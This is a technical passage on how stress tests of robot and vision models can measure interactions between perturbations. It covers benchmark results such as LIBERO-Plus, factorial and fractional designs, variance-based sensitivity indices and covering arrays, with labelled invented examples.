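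In the first stage, they applied each of the 268 values alone in 18 scenes, using the two models that had done best without perturbations. They measured the effect with an R-Score, the percentage of its unperturbed success that a model keeps. They then ranked the attributes within each group, and the groups within each category, by how much each harmed performance.

The second stage built combinations from these rankings. Each group contributed only its most harmful attribute, at a value that had either done the most damage or best separated the two models. The researchers first tried all seven combinations of the three categories and kept the most harmful single category, the most harmful pair, and the set of all three. Within each of these, they started with the groups that had done the least harm alone and added the others one at a time. From 15 candidates, they again chose the most harmful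 combination for one, two and three categories, excluding any that reduced both models' performance to zero.

In the third stage they ran 12 models on all 270 scenes under the three chosen combinations, with 50 trials per scene.

| Categories | Attributes changed together | Mean R-Score |
|---|---|---|
| One | Movement noise, robot starting pose | 16.5 |
| Two | Movement noise, object size, image shift, vertical camera setting | 8.5 |
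| Three | Movement noise, object size, image shift, background, occlusion, light direction, colour of the placed object, image noise | 2.9 |

The score falls at each step, as it would without any interaction. If each attribute independently left a model with 65% of its success, two attributes would leave 42% of its original success, four would leave 18% and eight would leave 3%. The combinations also contain different attributes, so the second does not simply add to the first. The robot's starting pose, one of the most harmful attributes in the single tests, appears only in the first.

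To calculate an interaction, the researchers would need the score for each attribute alone, at the same value, in the same scenes and for the same models. The first stage comes closest, but it covers two models and 18 scenes. Comparing across stages gives odd results. Those two models averaged an R-Score of 13.6 with the worst starting pose alone, but 27.9 with starting pose and movement noise combined. This difference doesn't show that movement noise helps a badly placed robot, because the second figure comes from a different set of scenes and the combination may not have used the worst pose.

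The 12 models averaged only 22.3% on the unperturbed scenes, so an R-Score of 2.9 means most of them almost never succeeded. A test with scores this low can show that a combination is severe, but it can do little to compare severe combinations.

The screening can also discard the attributes that matter most for interactions. Suppose that moving the camera further away does no harm in good light but causes failures in dim light, while tilting the camera always does slight harm. Tilt scores worse in the single tests, so it is the only camera attribute used in the combinations, and nobody tests the greater distance in dim light. At most 11 of the 33 attributes can reach the second stage. The same happens to values that do little harm alone but are harmful in combination. The researchers add groups with weak single effects first, so these groups are included in the combinations, but only through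 their most harmful attribute.

*VLA-GAUGE* reports a training experiment that could be read as evidence that combinations need separate treatment. The researchers fine-tuned the model π0.5 on successful trials recorded under variants of the four-attribute combination, which raised its robustness score under that combination by 31.8 points on new scenes. Fine-tuning on the single-change data from LIBERO-Plus, a larger dataset, raised the score by only 10.9 points.

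However, the first dataset differs in two ways: it contains combinations, and it contains the exact attributes used in the final test. The LIBERO-Plus training data include camera changes but not movement noise, object size changes or image shifts. The model trained on them may have gained less because three of the four changes were missing, rather than because the changes appeared separately. A fairer comparison would train one copy of the model on the four changes together and another on the same changes one at a time.

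### Pairs that appear not to compound

In an earlier experiment, by contrast, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) concluded that adding a new background or new distracting objects to a new table texture made a robot's task no harder than the new texture alone (*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*). The physical robot, which picked up objects named in an instruction, succeeded in 91.7% of trials under normal conditions and 52.8% with the new texture. It succeeded in 55.6% with the new texture and background, and 50.0% with the new texture and distracting objects.

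These percentages match 19, 20 and 18 successes in 36 trials, so each pair of factors differs from table texture alone by one success. With so few trials, the observed 50.0% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 34% to 66%.

| Added to the new table texture | Success with that change alone | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction | Log-odds prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
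| New background | 88.9% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 44.8% | 55.6% |
| New distracting objects | 80.6% | 41.7% | 46.4% | 29.6% | 50.0% |

Both results are better than all three predictions, which suggests, if anything, that the changes overlap rather than compound. But the additive and multiplicative predictions are well within the margin of error. The data are consistent both with losses that add and with a second change that causes no further loss.

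Xie and colleagues also tested all 21 pairs of seven factors in simulation, on three tasks with five training runs each. They compared the success rate of each pair, $P_{AB}$, with that of whichever factor did more harm alone:

$$\frac{P_{AB} - \min(P_A, P_B)}{\min(P_A, P_B)}.$$

For 16 of the 21 pairs, the result was between −6% and 6%. Two of the other five pairs were easier than the harder factor alone. The researchers take this to mean that factors can be studied independently.

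A result of zero on this measure is an interaction on the additive scale. If $A$ is the harder factor, $P_0$ is the baseline rate, and $P_{AB} = P_A$, then the additive contrast $P_{AB} - P_A - P_B + P_0$ reduces to $P_0 - P_B$, which is positive whenever $B$ does any harm alone. "No compounding" here means that the easier factor adds no damage once the harder one is present.

When effects are small, the measure can also miss losses that add in full. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time, 86% after one change and 82% after another. If the losses add, it succeeds 78% of the time with both changes. That is 4.9% below the harder factor's 82%, within the range that Xie and colleagues treat as no compounding. Their simulated effects were sometimes this small. When they trained on 100 different environments, each factor alone lowered the success rate by less than 10 percentage points.

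### Why the studies disagree

Differences in measurement scale explain part of the disagreement between Xie and colleagues and Fei and colleagues, but their results still differ when compared on the same measure. By Xie and colleagues' formula, all 15 pairs in LIBERO-Plus are well below zero, meaning that a second change nearly always reduced performance considerably further. The values range from −18% for background with light to −51% for camera with robot start.

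The strength of the changes is a likely reason. In the pairwise experiment on LIBERO-Plus, even the mildest change alone lowered the success rate by 11 points, and changing the robot's starting position lowered it by 58. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, while in Xie and colleagues' main simulated tests the camera moved by at most 2.5 centimetres along each axis. If one of two changes does no harm alone, the additive, multiplicative and log-odds predictions all equal the success rate for the other change, and so does Xie and colleagues' comparison value, the rate for the harder factor alone. The predictions differ only when both changes noticeably lower the success rate.

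Very strong changes make interactions hard to measure, because success can't fall below zero. Colosseum V2, by Morgan and colleagues, builds on Colosseum, an earlier benchmark that mostly tested perturbations one at a time. Its condition with all the perturbations at once is useful for testing whether a model can still succeed in the worst case, but it measures interaction poorly for the models they tested. On two-armed tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 12.6% of trials without any perturbation. Replacing its instruction with random words removed, on average, 91.2% of its success. Any further change could remove at most the remaining 8.8%, however badly it interacted with the first.

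Some changes in Colosseum V2 also help the robot, and these can offset harmful ones in a combined score. Making an object larger, such as a banana the robot had to scoop up, often made it easier to handle.

The measured interaction also depends on which pairs are tested. For the physical robot, Xie and colleagues paired the factors that varied most in the training data, which the robot had the best chance of handling. *VLA-GAUGE* looked for harmful combinations. Neither selection shows how strongly an average pair interacts. The pairwise experiment in LIBERO-Plus and the simulated one by Xie and colleagues are more informative about the average because they cover every pair of the chosen factors, though their results still depend on which factors were chosen.

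### What happens in individual scenes

All of these results are averages over many scenes, which can hide the kind of failure that Leclerc and colleagues found. They had 408 backgrounds available, so a failure against one of them would barely affect the average accuracy at 2x zoom.

Sawada and Kasahara avoided this by following individual scenes. They fixed 400 configurations, each with its own task, starting position and set of perturbation values. They ran each configuration under each of the six perturbations separately, then under all six together at the same values. An *emergent failure* is a configuration that passes all six single tests but fails the combined one. A *compensated success* fails at least one single test but passes the combined one.

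OpenVLA-OFT, the model from the LIBERO-Plus experiment, had 54 emergent failures and 55 compensated successes at the middle of three severities. Because these nearly cancelled out, its success rate in the combined test was only 0.25 points higher than the share of configurations that had passed all six single tests. Someone comparing only the two rates would see almost no effect from combining the changes, although 109 of the 400 configurations had a different outcome.

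Some of the 55 compensated successes may be borderline episodes, like those in RoboCasa-Shift where tiny camera movements changed the outcome in either direction. In such episodes, one perturbation need not have counteracted the harm done by another.

Across six models and three severities, there was a statistically clear difference between the success rate in the combined test and the share that had passed every single-factor test in 10 of 18 cases. For a model called VLA-JEPA at the middle severity, the combined success rate was 11 percentage points lower.

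At the mildest severity VLA-JEPA looked much more robust, with a success rate of 87% in the combined test. The published rates give these counts:

| | Passed the combined test | Failed the combined test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all six single tests | 313 | 39 |
| Failed at least one single test | 35 | 13 |

Of the 52 configurations that failed the combined test, 39 had passed every single-change test, so running each configuration once under each change would have given no warning of those failures. The single-change tests were still somewhat predictive. Of the configurations that failed at least one, 27% also failed the combined test, compared with 11% of those that passed them all.

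VLA-JEPA draws random numbers as it acts, so some of the 39 emergent failures may be due to chance. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the whole evaluation with a new random seed and got similar rates of emergent failure. That rules out an unusual first run, but the rates could also be similar if different configurations failed each time. Without perturbations, the model failed in 2.4% of trials, which would account for about eight failures among 352 configurations.

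Emergent failures also don't prove that factors interact. Suppose each of the six changes has an independent 2% chance of causing failure in every configuration, and nothing else causes failures. The factors then don't interact on the multiplicative scale. Each configuration has a $0.98^6$, or 88.6%, chance of passing all six single tests, and the same chance of passing the combined test. About 10.1% of configurations would therefore pass every single test and fail the combined one, slightly more than the 9.75% observed for VLA-JEPA.

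In that imaginary case, a one-factor sweep could still predict the combined failure rate, given enough repetitions to measure each 2% risk. With a true interaction, such as a robot that fails only when the light is dim and the camera is turned, the single tests could not predict the combined failure rate however often they were repeated. Running each test once per configuration isn't enough to distinguish these two cases, but repeating the single and combined tests several times on the 39 configurations would be.

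If the failures persisted, the tester would still not know which changes were responsible, because the combined test applies all six. There are 57 possible combinations of two or more of the six changes, and Sawada and Kasahara ran one.

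## How can a designed experiment measure interactions without testing every combination?

Testers can estimate interactions from a small share of all combinations if they choose the combinations according to a plan. A *factorial design* is a plan that varies several factors together, either in all combinations (a full factorial) or in a chosen subset (a fractional factorial).

The idea comes from agriculture. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1926) recommended giving Nature "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". He rejected the common advice to ask one question at a time because the answer to one question often depends on another.

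In *Complex Experiments*, Yates (1935) gives the example of a newly introduced crop, where one team tests fertilizers on a single variety while another compares varieties at a single level of fertilizer. If the second team recommends a different variety, the first team will have tested fertilizers on a variety that nobody will grow. Growing every variety at every fertilizer level would show whether the varieties respond differently. If they respond alike, every plot helps compare both the varieties and the fertilizer levels.

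In the Broadbalk wheat field at the Rothamsted research station in England, the estimated effect of a particular mineral depends mostly on the difference between two plots. In Rothamsted's Hoosfield barley field, laid out in 1852, the plots receive potash, phosphate and several forms of nitrogen in every possible combination, so each comparison uses almost the whole field.

### All eight combinations of three factors

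Suppose a tester renders objects in two poses, under two lighting conditions and against two backgrounds. The accuracies below are invented.

| Pose | Light | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Normal | Plain | 96% |
| Tilted | Normal | Plain | 88% |
| Upright | Dim | Plain | 92% |
| Upright | Normal | Cluttered | 90% |
| Tilted | Dim | Plain | 68% |
| Tilted | Normal | Cluttered | 86% |
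| Upright | Dim | Cluttered | 86% |
| Tilted | Dim | Cluttered | 58% |

The main effect of pose is the average of the four tilted conditions minus the average of the four upright ones, or 75 − 91 = −16 points. Grouping the same eight numbers by light and then by background gives main effects of −14 and −6 points.

To find the interaction between pose and light, the tester measures the effect of tilting under each kind of light. Averaged over backgrounds, tilting lowers the score by 6 points in normal light and 26 in dim light. Yates defines the interaction as half the difference between these effects, here (−26 + 6)/2 = −10. Doubling it gives −20, the additive contrast from the earlier sections averaged over the two backgrounds. Yates added the factor of one half so that the experiment measures main effects and interactions with equal precision.

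The three-factor interaction is also half a difference: the pose–light interaction is −12 on the cluttered background and −8 on the plain one, which gives −2.

One formula covers all seven effects. Give each factor a sign $x$, which is −1 at the baseline level and +1 at the changed level. For any set $S$ of factors, the effect is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{8 conditions}} y \prod_{i\in S} x_i.$$

| Effect | Estimate, in points |
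|---|---|
| Pose | −16 |
| Light | −14 |
| Background | −6 |
| Pose × light | −10 |
| Pose × background | 0 |
| Light × background | −2 |
| Pose × light × background | −2 |

A one-factor-at-a-time sweep would use only the first four rows of the accuracy table. It would show losses of 8, 4 and 6 points. Subtracting their sum from the baseline predicts 78% accuracy with all three changes together, but the actual accuracy is 58%.

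With 100 images per condition, each of the seven estimates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The pose–light interaction stands out clearly from this noise, but either of the two effects of −2 could easily be due to chance.

Factorial designs also measure main effects more precisely when every condition is equally noisy. Each main effect here compares two averages of four conditions, while a sweep compares two single conditions. To be as precise, the sweep would need four times as many images per condition, or twice as many in total. That advantage disappears in this example because the sweep's accuracies are closer to 100% and so vary less from sample to sample. With the same 800 images spread over its four conditions, the sweep would have standard errors of 2.4 to 2.7 points for its three effects. The factorial design also measures the interactions with those 800 images.

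Real interactions can be hard to establish even with a full factorial experiment. In a pea experiment that Yates analyses, nitrogen raised the total yield of six plots by 47.8 pounds without potash but by only 19.6 pounds with it. The interaction was not statistically significant, so Yates preferred the average response, 33.7 pounds, as the best estimate. He pointed out that if the interaction were real, someone who had tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have wrongly dismissed its effect as trivial.

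Yates warned, too, that the additive scale behind these definitions is "provisionally imposed by the statistician".

### Running only half the combinations

A tester who can run only four of the eight conditions might choose those in which the three signs multiply to +1. These are the three conditions with a single change and the one with all three changes. The other half consists of the baseline and the three conditions with two changes.

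| Main effect | All eight conditions | Half with product +1 | Half with product −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | −16 | −18 | −14 |
| Light | −14 | −14 | −14 |
| Background | −6 | −16 | +4 |

Clutter appears to subtract 16 points in the +1 half and add 4 in the other, because each estimate mixes the background effect (−6) with the pose–light interaction (−10). In the +1 half, the sign for background always equals the product of the signs for pose and light, so both effects are calculated the same way and the result is their sum, −6 − 10 = −16. In the other half, the sign for background is always the opposite of that product, so the result is the difference, −6 + 10 = +4.

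This inability to tell effects apart is called *aliasing*. Extra images of the same four conditions would not remove it, but running the other half would, because the average of −16 and +4 is the background effect, −6, and half their difference is the interaction, −10.

A *generator* is the product of factors that the tester holds fixed to select the fraction. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* describes the same half with factors A, B and C, and writes the rule as $I = ABC$, where $I$ is a column of +1s. Multiplying both sides of this *defining relation* by $A$ gives the alias $A = BC$, since $A^2 = I$. In the same way, $B = AC$ and $C = AB$. The three-factor interaction shifts the estimate of the overall average, and the tester cannot measure it from this half.

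The *resolution* of a design is the number of letters in the shortest word of its defining relation, as Maghsoodloo explains in course notes. The half above has resolution III, so main effects share their estimates with two-factor interactions. At resolution IV, main effects do not share estimates with two-factor interactions, but some two-factor interactions share estimates with one another. A resolution V design gives separate estimates of all main effects and two-factor interactions, as long as interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

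*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes an eight-run experiment that varied acid concentration, catalyst concentration, temperature and monomer concentration to make a product more stable. The defining relation is $I = ABCD$, so the design has resolution IV. The experimenter can estimate the four main effects and three sums of two-factor interactions: AB + CD, AC + BD, and AD + BC. If a stress tester used this design for pose, light, background and camera distance, a large estimate for the interaction between pose and light could instead be due to the interaction between background and distance. A few more scenes, chosen to separate the two interactions, would show which one was responsible.

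For ten factors at two levels, the standard designs range from a few scenes to more than a thousand.

| Design for ten factors | Conditions | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OFAT sweep | 11 | Effects at the baseline only |
| Resolution III | 16 | Main effects, if no two-factor interactions exist |
| Resolution IV | 32 | Main effects, plus sums of two-factor interactions |
| Resolution V | 128 | Main effects and every two-factor interaction |
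| Full factorial | 1,024 | Everything |

Ten factors have ten main effects and 45 two-factor interactions. Together with the average, these make 56 unknowns, so a design needs at least 56 conditions to estimate them all. The resolution V design uses one eighth of the conditions in the full factorial. As factors are added, the number of pairs grows far more slowly than the number of combinations.

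In the pairwise experiment on LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues tested a robot model under six changes, individually and in all 15 pairs. Together with the unperturbed condition, these tests cover 22 of the 64 combinations in a full two-level factorial. A statistical model with an average, six main effects and 15 two-factor interactions also has 22 parameters, so it would fit the results perfectly even if large three-factor interactions existed.

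A half fraction with 32 conditions would have resolution VI, and each interaction estimate would use data from all 32. If all trials were equally noisy, dividing the experiment's 42,000 trials among those conditions would cut the standard error of an interaction by more than half. But many of the scenes would combine three or more changes. Pairs alone had lowered success to between 19% and 67%, so the design would need milder changes.

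### Which interactions can a tester ignore?

A fractional design needs fewer scenes because it assumes that some effects are negligible. *Effect sparsity* is the assumption that only a few effects matter. *Effect hierarchy* means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones. *Effect heredity* means that interactions occur mostly among factors that also have main effects.

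Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, checked these assumptions against 113 sets of results from published full factorial experiments in engineering. Li used Lenth's method, a statistical rule, to sort the effects into active and inactive. Li also published the survey with Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey.

| Kind of effect | Possible effects | Active | Share active |
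|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% |
| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 63 | 11% |
| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 26 | 6.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 4 | 2.8% |

Heredity was also strong. Two-factor interactions were active in 33% of cases when both factors had active main effects, 4.5% when only one did, and 0.48% when neither did.

These rates support the assumptions as tendencies, but there are many exceptions. Twelve factors form 66 pairs and 220 triples. At the rates in the table, about seven pairs and 15 triples would interact, so Li expects about twice as many active three-factor interactions as two-factor ones. Using a resolution V design means assuming that all three-factor interactions are negligible.

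One experiment in the survey tested how seven factors affect the drag in a disengaged clutch. The grooving of the friction material had an inactive main effect of only 0.067 foot-pounds, but it took part in five of the nine active two-factor interactions. An engineer who first screened the factors by main effect would have dropped it. When Li analysed the logarithm of the drag instead of the drag itself, the number of active two-factor interactions rose from nine to twelve.

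The rates may not describe a typical engineering system. Li notes that researchers often run a full factorial only after a smaller experiment has eliminated the unimportant factors, which would inflate every percentage. Lenth's method can lower the percentages instead. It estimates the noise from the smaller effects in each experiment, on the assumption that most effects are inactive, so it can miss active effects when an experiment has many.

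There are stronger reasons to doubt that the rates apply to neural networks. The survey covers physical devices and processes, often with a continuous measurement such as torque. A stress test often records only success or failure, and this cut-off can create interactions even when the factors' effects on the underlying score are additive. Networks can also learn redundant cues, which badly violate the assumptions.

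Neither sparsity nor hierarchy holds in the earlier case of a model that needs only one of five cues. The model fails in just one of the 32 combinations, the scene with no cues. Each effect is one sixteenth of a sum in which half the accuracies count positively and half negatively. If all 32 accuracies were 1, every sum would be zero, so the single failure makes every effect either +1/16 or −1/16. All 31 effects, from the main effects to the five-factor interaction, are therefore the same size.

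A half fraction of this experiment has 16 conditions. If it excludes the scene with no cues, the model passes every test, and the tester estimates all the effects as zero.

In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, Box describes this problem as a game in which one player chooses a strategy for exploring an unknown system and a devil's advocate then chooses the system. The advocate picks large interactions to defeat one-factor-at-a-time testing, and large three-factor interactions to defeat a fractional factorial. Every design that skips combinations therefore depends on an assumption about the system. There is little evidence about whether such assumptions hold for neural networks, because the robot experiments described earlier measured pairs of changes, with only one or two tests of larger combinations.

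### A defence of changing one factor at a time

Engineers sometimes have a good reason to prefer one-factor methods. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer study an adaptive version in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*. The engineer measures a starting design, changes one factor, and keeps the change only if the result improves. The engineer then changes the next factor in the best design found so far, and continues until every factor has been tested. Unlike an ordinary OFAT sweep, this procedure can combine several changes.

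Frey and colleagues compared it with orthogonal arrays, which are balanced fractional designs that engineers often use to estimate main effects. Both methods take eight runs for seven two-level factors, but the array estimates each main effect with a quarter of the variance. To find out which method produces better designs, the researchers took 66 measured responses from 27 published full factorial experiments. These experiments had tested every combination, so the researchers could simulate each method 1,000 times per response, with random starting points and added noise.

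The table gives the average improvement as a percentage of the largest possible improvement over an average design. The rows group the responses by the share of variation that comes from interactions. In the last two columns, the noise is as large as the factor effects.

| Share from interactions | Adaptive OFAT, no noise | Array, no noise | Adaptive OFAT, high noise | Array, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
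| Up to 10% | 100 | 99 | 69 | 75 |
| 10–25% | 96 | 90 | 64 | 70 |
| 25–50% | 86 | 67 | 56 | 50 |
| Over 50% | 80 | 39 | 59 | 35 |

Adaptive OFAT tended to do better than an array when noise was less than a quarter of the factor effects or when interactions made up more than a quarter of them. The second result is surprising because adaptive OFAT cannot measure interactions. One likely reason is that it tests each change in the design the engineer will use, while an array averages over designs the engineer will discard.

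One experiment tested how to make sprayed alumina coatings less porous. A lower detonation rate gave better coatings on average across all the other settings, but with the other three factors at their best settings, the higher rate reduced porosity from 2.13% to 1.02%. Without noise, the array never led to this best design and achieved about 75% of the possible improvement, compared with 90% for adaptive OFAT.

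The study covers systems with at most six factors and measures success by the quality of the final design. *Using ensemble techniques to advance adaptive one-factor-at-a-time experimentation* (Sudarsanam and Frey, 2011) extends the method by running it several times, for example from different starting points, and combining the conclusions.

A stress tester could reverse the rule and keep every change that lowers accuracy. In the invented data, tilting the object, dimming the light and adding clutter in turn would lower accuracy from 96% to 88%, then 68%, then 58%, the lowest of the eight conditions. The reversed rule would fail on the classifier that recognises cows by either grass or a fence. Removing the grass alone doesn't lower accuracy, so the tester would put it back before removing the fence and never test a scene with neither. Even when it works, the procedure finds one bad scene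 and leaves most of the others untested.

### Dividing up the variance

Many factors in a simulator, such as camera angle and brightness, vary continuously. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* handles them by sampling scenes from the whole factor space and working out how much of the variance in the outcome comes from each factor.

The *first-order index* $S_i$ measures what factor $i$ contributes by itself. Saltelli and colleagues explain it as the expected fraction by which the variance would fall if the tester could fix that factor. The *total-order index* $T_i$ also includes every interaction in which the factor takes part. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, give the formulas

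$$S_i = \frac{V\!\left(E[y \mid x_i]\right)}{V(y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{E\!\left[V(y \mid x_{\sim i})\right]}{V(y)},$$

where $E$ is an average, $V$ is a variance and $x_{\sim i}$ means all the factors except $i$.

If all combinations are equally likely, the eight invented accuracies have a mean of 83% and a variance of 149. Average accuracy is 91% for upright objects and 75% for tilted ones, each 8 points from the mean, so pose alone contributes a variance of $8^2 = 64$. Its first-order index is 64/149, or 0.43.

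To compute the total-order index for pose, the tester fixes light and background and measures how much accuracy varies with pose. The variance is the square of half the difference between the two accuracies. It is 16 in normal light on a plain background (96% and 88%), 144 in dim light on a plain background, 4 in normal light with clutter, and 196 in dim light with clutter. The average is 90, and dividing it by the total variance of 149 gives an index of 0.60.

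| Factor | First-order index | Total-order index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Light | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Background | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The gap is the share of variance from interactions that involve the factor. Pose and light both have large gaps, which suggests that they interact with each other. With ten factors, it would be less obvious which ones interact, and the tester would also have to estimate indices for pairs.

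A crossover produces the largest possible gap between a factor's first-order and total-order indices. Background and instruction each have a first-order index of 0 and a total-order index of 1 for the robot that succeeded 95% of the time when they matched and never when they didn't.

### How to choose the sample

The simplest sample draws each setting at random. A *Latin hypercube* spreads the scenes more evenly. For $N$ scenes, it divides the range of every factor into $N$ equal bands and uses each band once, pairing the bands of different factors at random. Quasi-random sequences also leave smaller gaps than random numbers do. However, Puy and colleagues cite evidence that plain random sampling can give more accurate indices when high-order interactions are important.

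To estimate the indices, the tester generates two separate samples, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ scenes. For each factor $i$, a further sample $A_B^{(i)}$ copies the scenes in $A$ but takes the setting of factor $i$ from $B$. Every scene in $A$ therefore has a partner that differs in only one factor. Jansen's estimator averages the squared differences between partners:

$$\hat T_i = \frac{1}{2N\,V(y)}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\left[f(A)_v - f\!\left(A_B^{(i)}\right)_v\right]^2.$$

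It was among the most accurate of the eight estimators that Puy and colleagues compared, both for ranking the factors and for estimating the indices. They tested the estimators on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs and many interactions.

Two base samples, plus one mixed sample for each of the $k$ factors, make $N(k+2)$ scenes when each sample contains $N$ scenes. This is enough to estimate the first-order and total-order indices of all $k$ factors. Ten factors with $N = 1{,}000$ require 12,000 scenes, which would take 50 hours at fifteen seconds each. A full factorial design with five levels per factor would take more than four and a half years.

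Morris's method, which repeats an OFAT sweep from random baselines, can serve as a first step that takes less computation. A factor whose effects are all close to zero is a candidate for removal before the more computationally demanding analysis. Averaging the absolute sizes of the effects keeps positive and negative effects in a crossover from cancelling. The result can still depend heavily on how far each step moves a factor. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues write in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* that analysts generally overlook this choice.

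*A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) describes an even smaller test that uses two OFAT sweeps starting from opposite ends of the factor space. In the invented example, tilting the object lowers accuracy by 8 points when nothing else changes. When the light is already dim and the background cluttered, tilting it lowers accuracy by 28 points, from 86% to 58%. The 20-point difference is the combined contribution of all interactions involving pose, and it applies only to the change between these two particular scenes.

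This method takes $2(k+1)$ scenes for $k$ factors, or 22 for ten. When applied to a model of a nuclear reactor accident, it showed that interactions largely determined the calculated change in risk. The method can miss interactions if a factor raises the outcome in some settings and lowers it in others, because the interactions' contributions may cancel.

These methods work best when the same scene always gives the same result. If a robot policy draws random numbers, Jansen's estimator would count chance differences between two runs as an effect of the factor the tester changed, so a factor with no influence could have a positive index. Testers can use the same random seed for both runs, as in RoboCasa-Shift, or average over repeated runs.

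The usual formulas also assume that the factors vary independently. A simulator can make them do so, but dim light and image noise often occur together in real photographs. Razavi and colleagues distinguish such a *correlation*, which is a tendency of settings to occur together, from an interaction, which is their joint effect on the outcome. They warn that ignoring correlations can bias or even invalidate the results. An index calculated from independent settings may therefore misstate how much a factor matters where the model is used.

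### Why rare failures are easy to miss

Variance-based indices rank factors by their influence over the whole factor space, so a dangerous but rare combination can have almost no weight. Suppose blur alone makes a robot fail in 30% of scenes, and the robot also fails when brightness and camera angle are both within a particular 1% of their ranges. The variance of the outcome is then about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

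Brightness makes a difference only when the camera angle is in its critical range (1% of scenes) and blur hasn't already caused a failure (70%). In those scenes, the variance due to brightness is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Its total-order index is therefore

$$T_{\text{brightness}} \approx \frac{0.7 \times 0.01 \times 0.0099}{0.21} \approx 0.0003.$$

Analysts commonly hold a factor fixed in later work when its total-order index is close to zero. Here, if brightness were fixed outside the critical range, no later test would trigger the failure.

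Without the blur problem, the true total-order index of brightness would be about 0.99, since only the rare combination would cause any variation. But a tester has to find that combination before estimating the index. It occurs in one scene in 10,000, so 1,000 random scenes have about a 90% chance of missing it. If they miss it, the robot passes every test, the estimated variance is zero, and the index is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

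A Latin hypercube of 1,000 scenes does no better. It guarantees ten scenes with the critical brightness and ten with the critical camera angle, but it pairs the settings at random, so the chance that no scene has both is still about 90%.

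## What does testing every pair or triple of settings guarantee?

A *covering array* of strength $t$ is a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any $t$ factors appears at least once. An array of strength 2 or more therefore includes every pair of settings, whereas a random sample or a Latin hypercube can miss a harmful pair by chance. Fractional factorials keep combinations in balance so that the tester can estimate effects. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that dropping this balance makes it possible to build arrays for much larger problems.

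The array below covers every pair of levels for ten factors, A to J. A 0 means the factor is at its baseline, and a 1 means it has changed.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
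| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

You can check this by reading down any two columns. Columns A and J, for example, give 00, 10, 10, 11, 01 and 01, which include all four possibilities.

This works for all 45 pairs of columns because each column has three 1s among tests 2 to 6, and no two columns have them in the same three places. Any two sets of three places out of five must overlap, so 11 always appears. Since the sets differ, each column has a 1 where the other has a 0, which gives 10 and 01. Test 1 gives 00.

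Six tests are less than 1% of the 1,024 combinations in the full factorial. Covering every triple takes more tests, but Kuhn and colleagues print an array that does it in 13.

*t-way coverage* is the share of all possible $t$-factor combinations of levels that a test set contains. Ten two-level factors have 45 pairs with four combinations each, or 180 in total. A one-factor-at-a-time sweep of 11 scenes contains 135 of these, so its two-way coverage is 75%. It misses all 45 combinations in which both factors are changed. *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2014) concludes that the number of faults a test set finds can depend heavily on how many factors each fault involves, as well as on coverage.

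### How the number of tests grows

Any $t$ factors with $L$ levels each have $L^t$ combinations, and each test covers only one of them. A covering array therefore needs at least $L^t$ tests, even when there are few factors.

A counting argument shows that it doesn't need vastly more. Suppose the tester draws $N$ scenes at random from $k$ factors. A given combination of $t$ levels is missing from all of them with probability $(1-L^{-t})^N$, and there are $\binom{k}{t}L^t$ such combinations, so the expected number of missing combinations is

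$$\binom{k}{t}L^t\left(1-L^{-t}\right)^N.$$

If this is less than 1, at least one set of $N$ scenes must have no missing combinations. Taking logarithms, that happens once $N$ exceeds roughly

$$L^t \ln\!\left[\binom{k}{t}L^t\right].$$

The number of factors appears only inside the logarithm. For ten factors at five levels each, the exact version of this calculation guarantees that some array of 173 tests covers every pair of settings. For twenty factors, the guaranteed size is 208 tests. Doubling the number of factors adds 35 tests, while the full factorial grows from about 10 million combinations to 95 trillion.

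Raising the strength by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly $L$. Covering every triple of ten five-level factors takes up to 1,198 tests by the same calculation, or about five hours at fifteen seconds per scene.

The best arrays are considerably smaller than these limits. The calculation gives 569 tests to cover every triple of settings for ten four-level factors, but Kuhn and colleagues report an array with 151.

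### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a failure occurs whenever some $t$ factors take particular levels, whatever the levels of the other factors. A strength-$t$ array contains that combination, so at least one test triggers the failure. If every test passes, no combination of $t$ or fewer of the tested levels always causes failure.

The cow classifier that needs either grass or a fence fails whenever both are gone, so any pairwise array that includes those two factors exposes the failure. Exposing the same kind of failure in the classifier with five interchangeable cues requires a strength-5 array, which means testing all 32 combinations if those five cues are the only factors.

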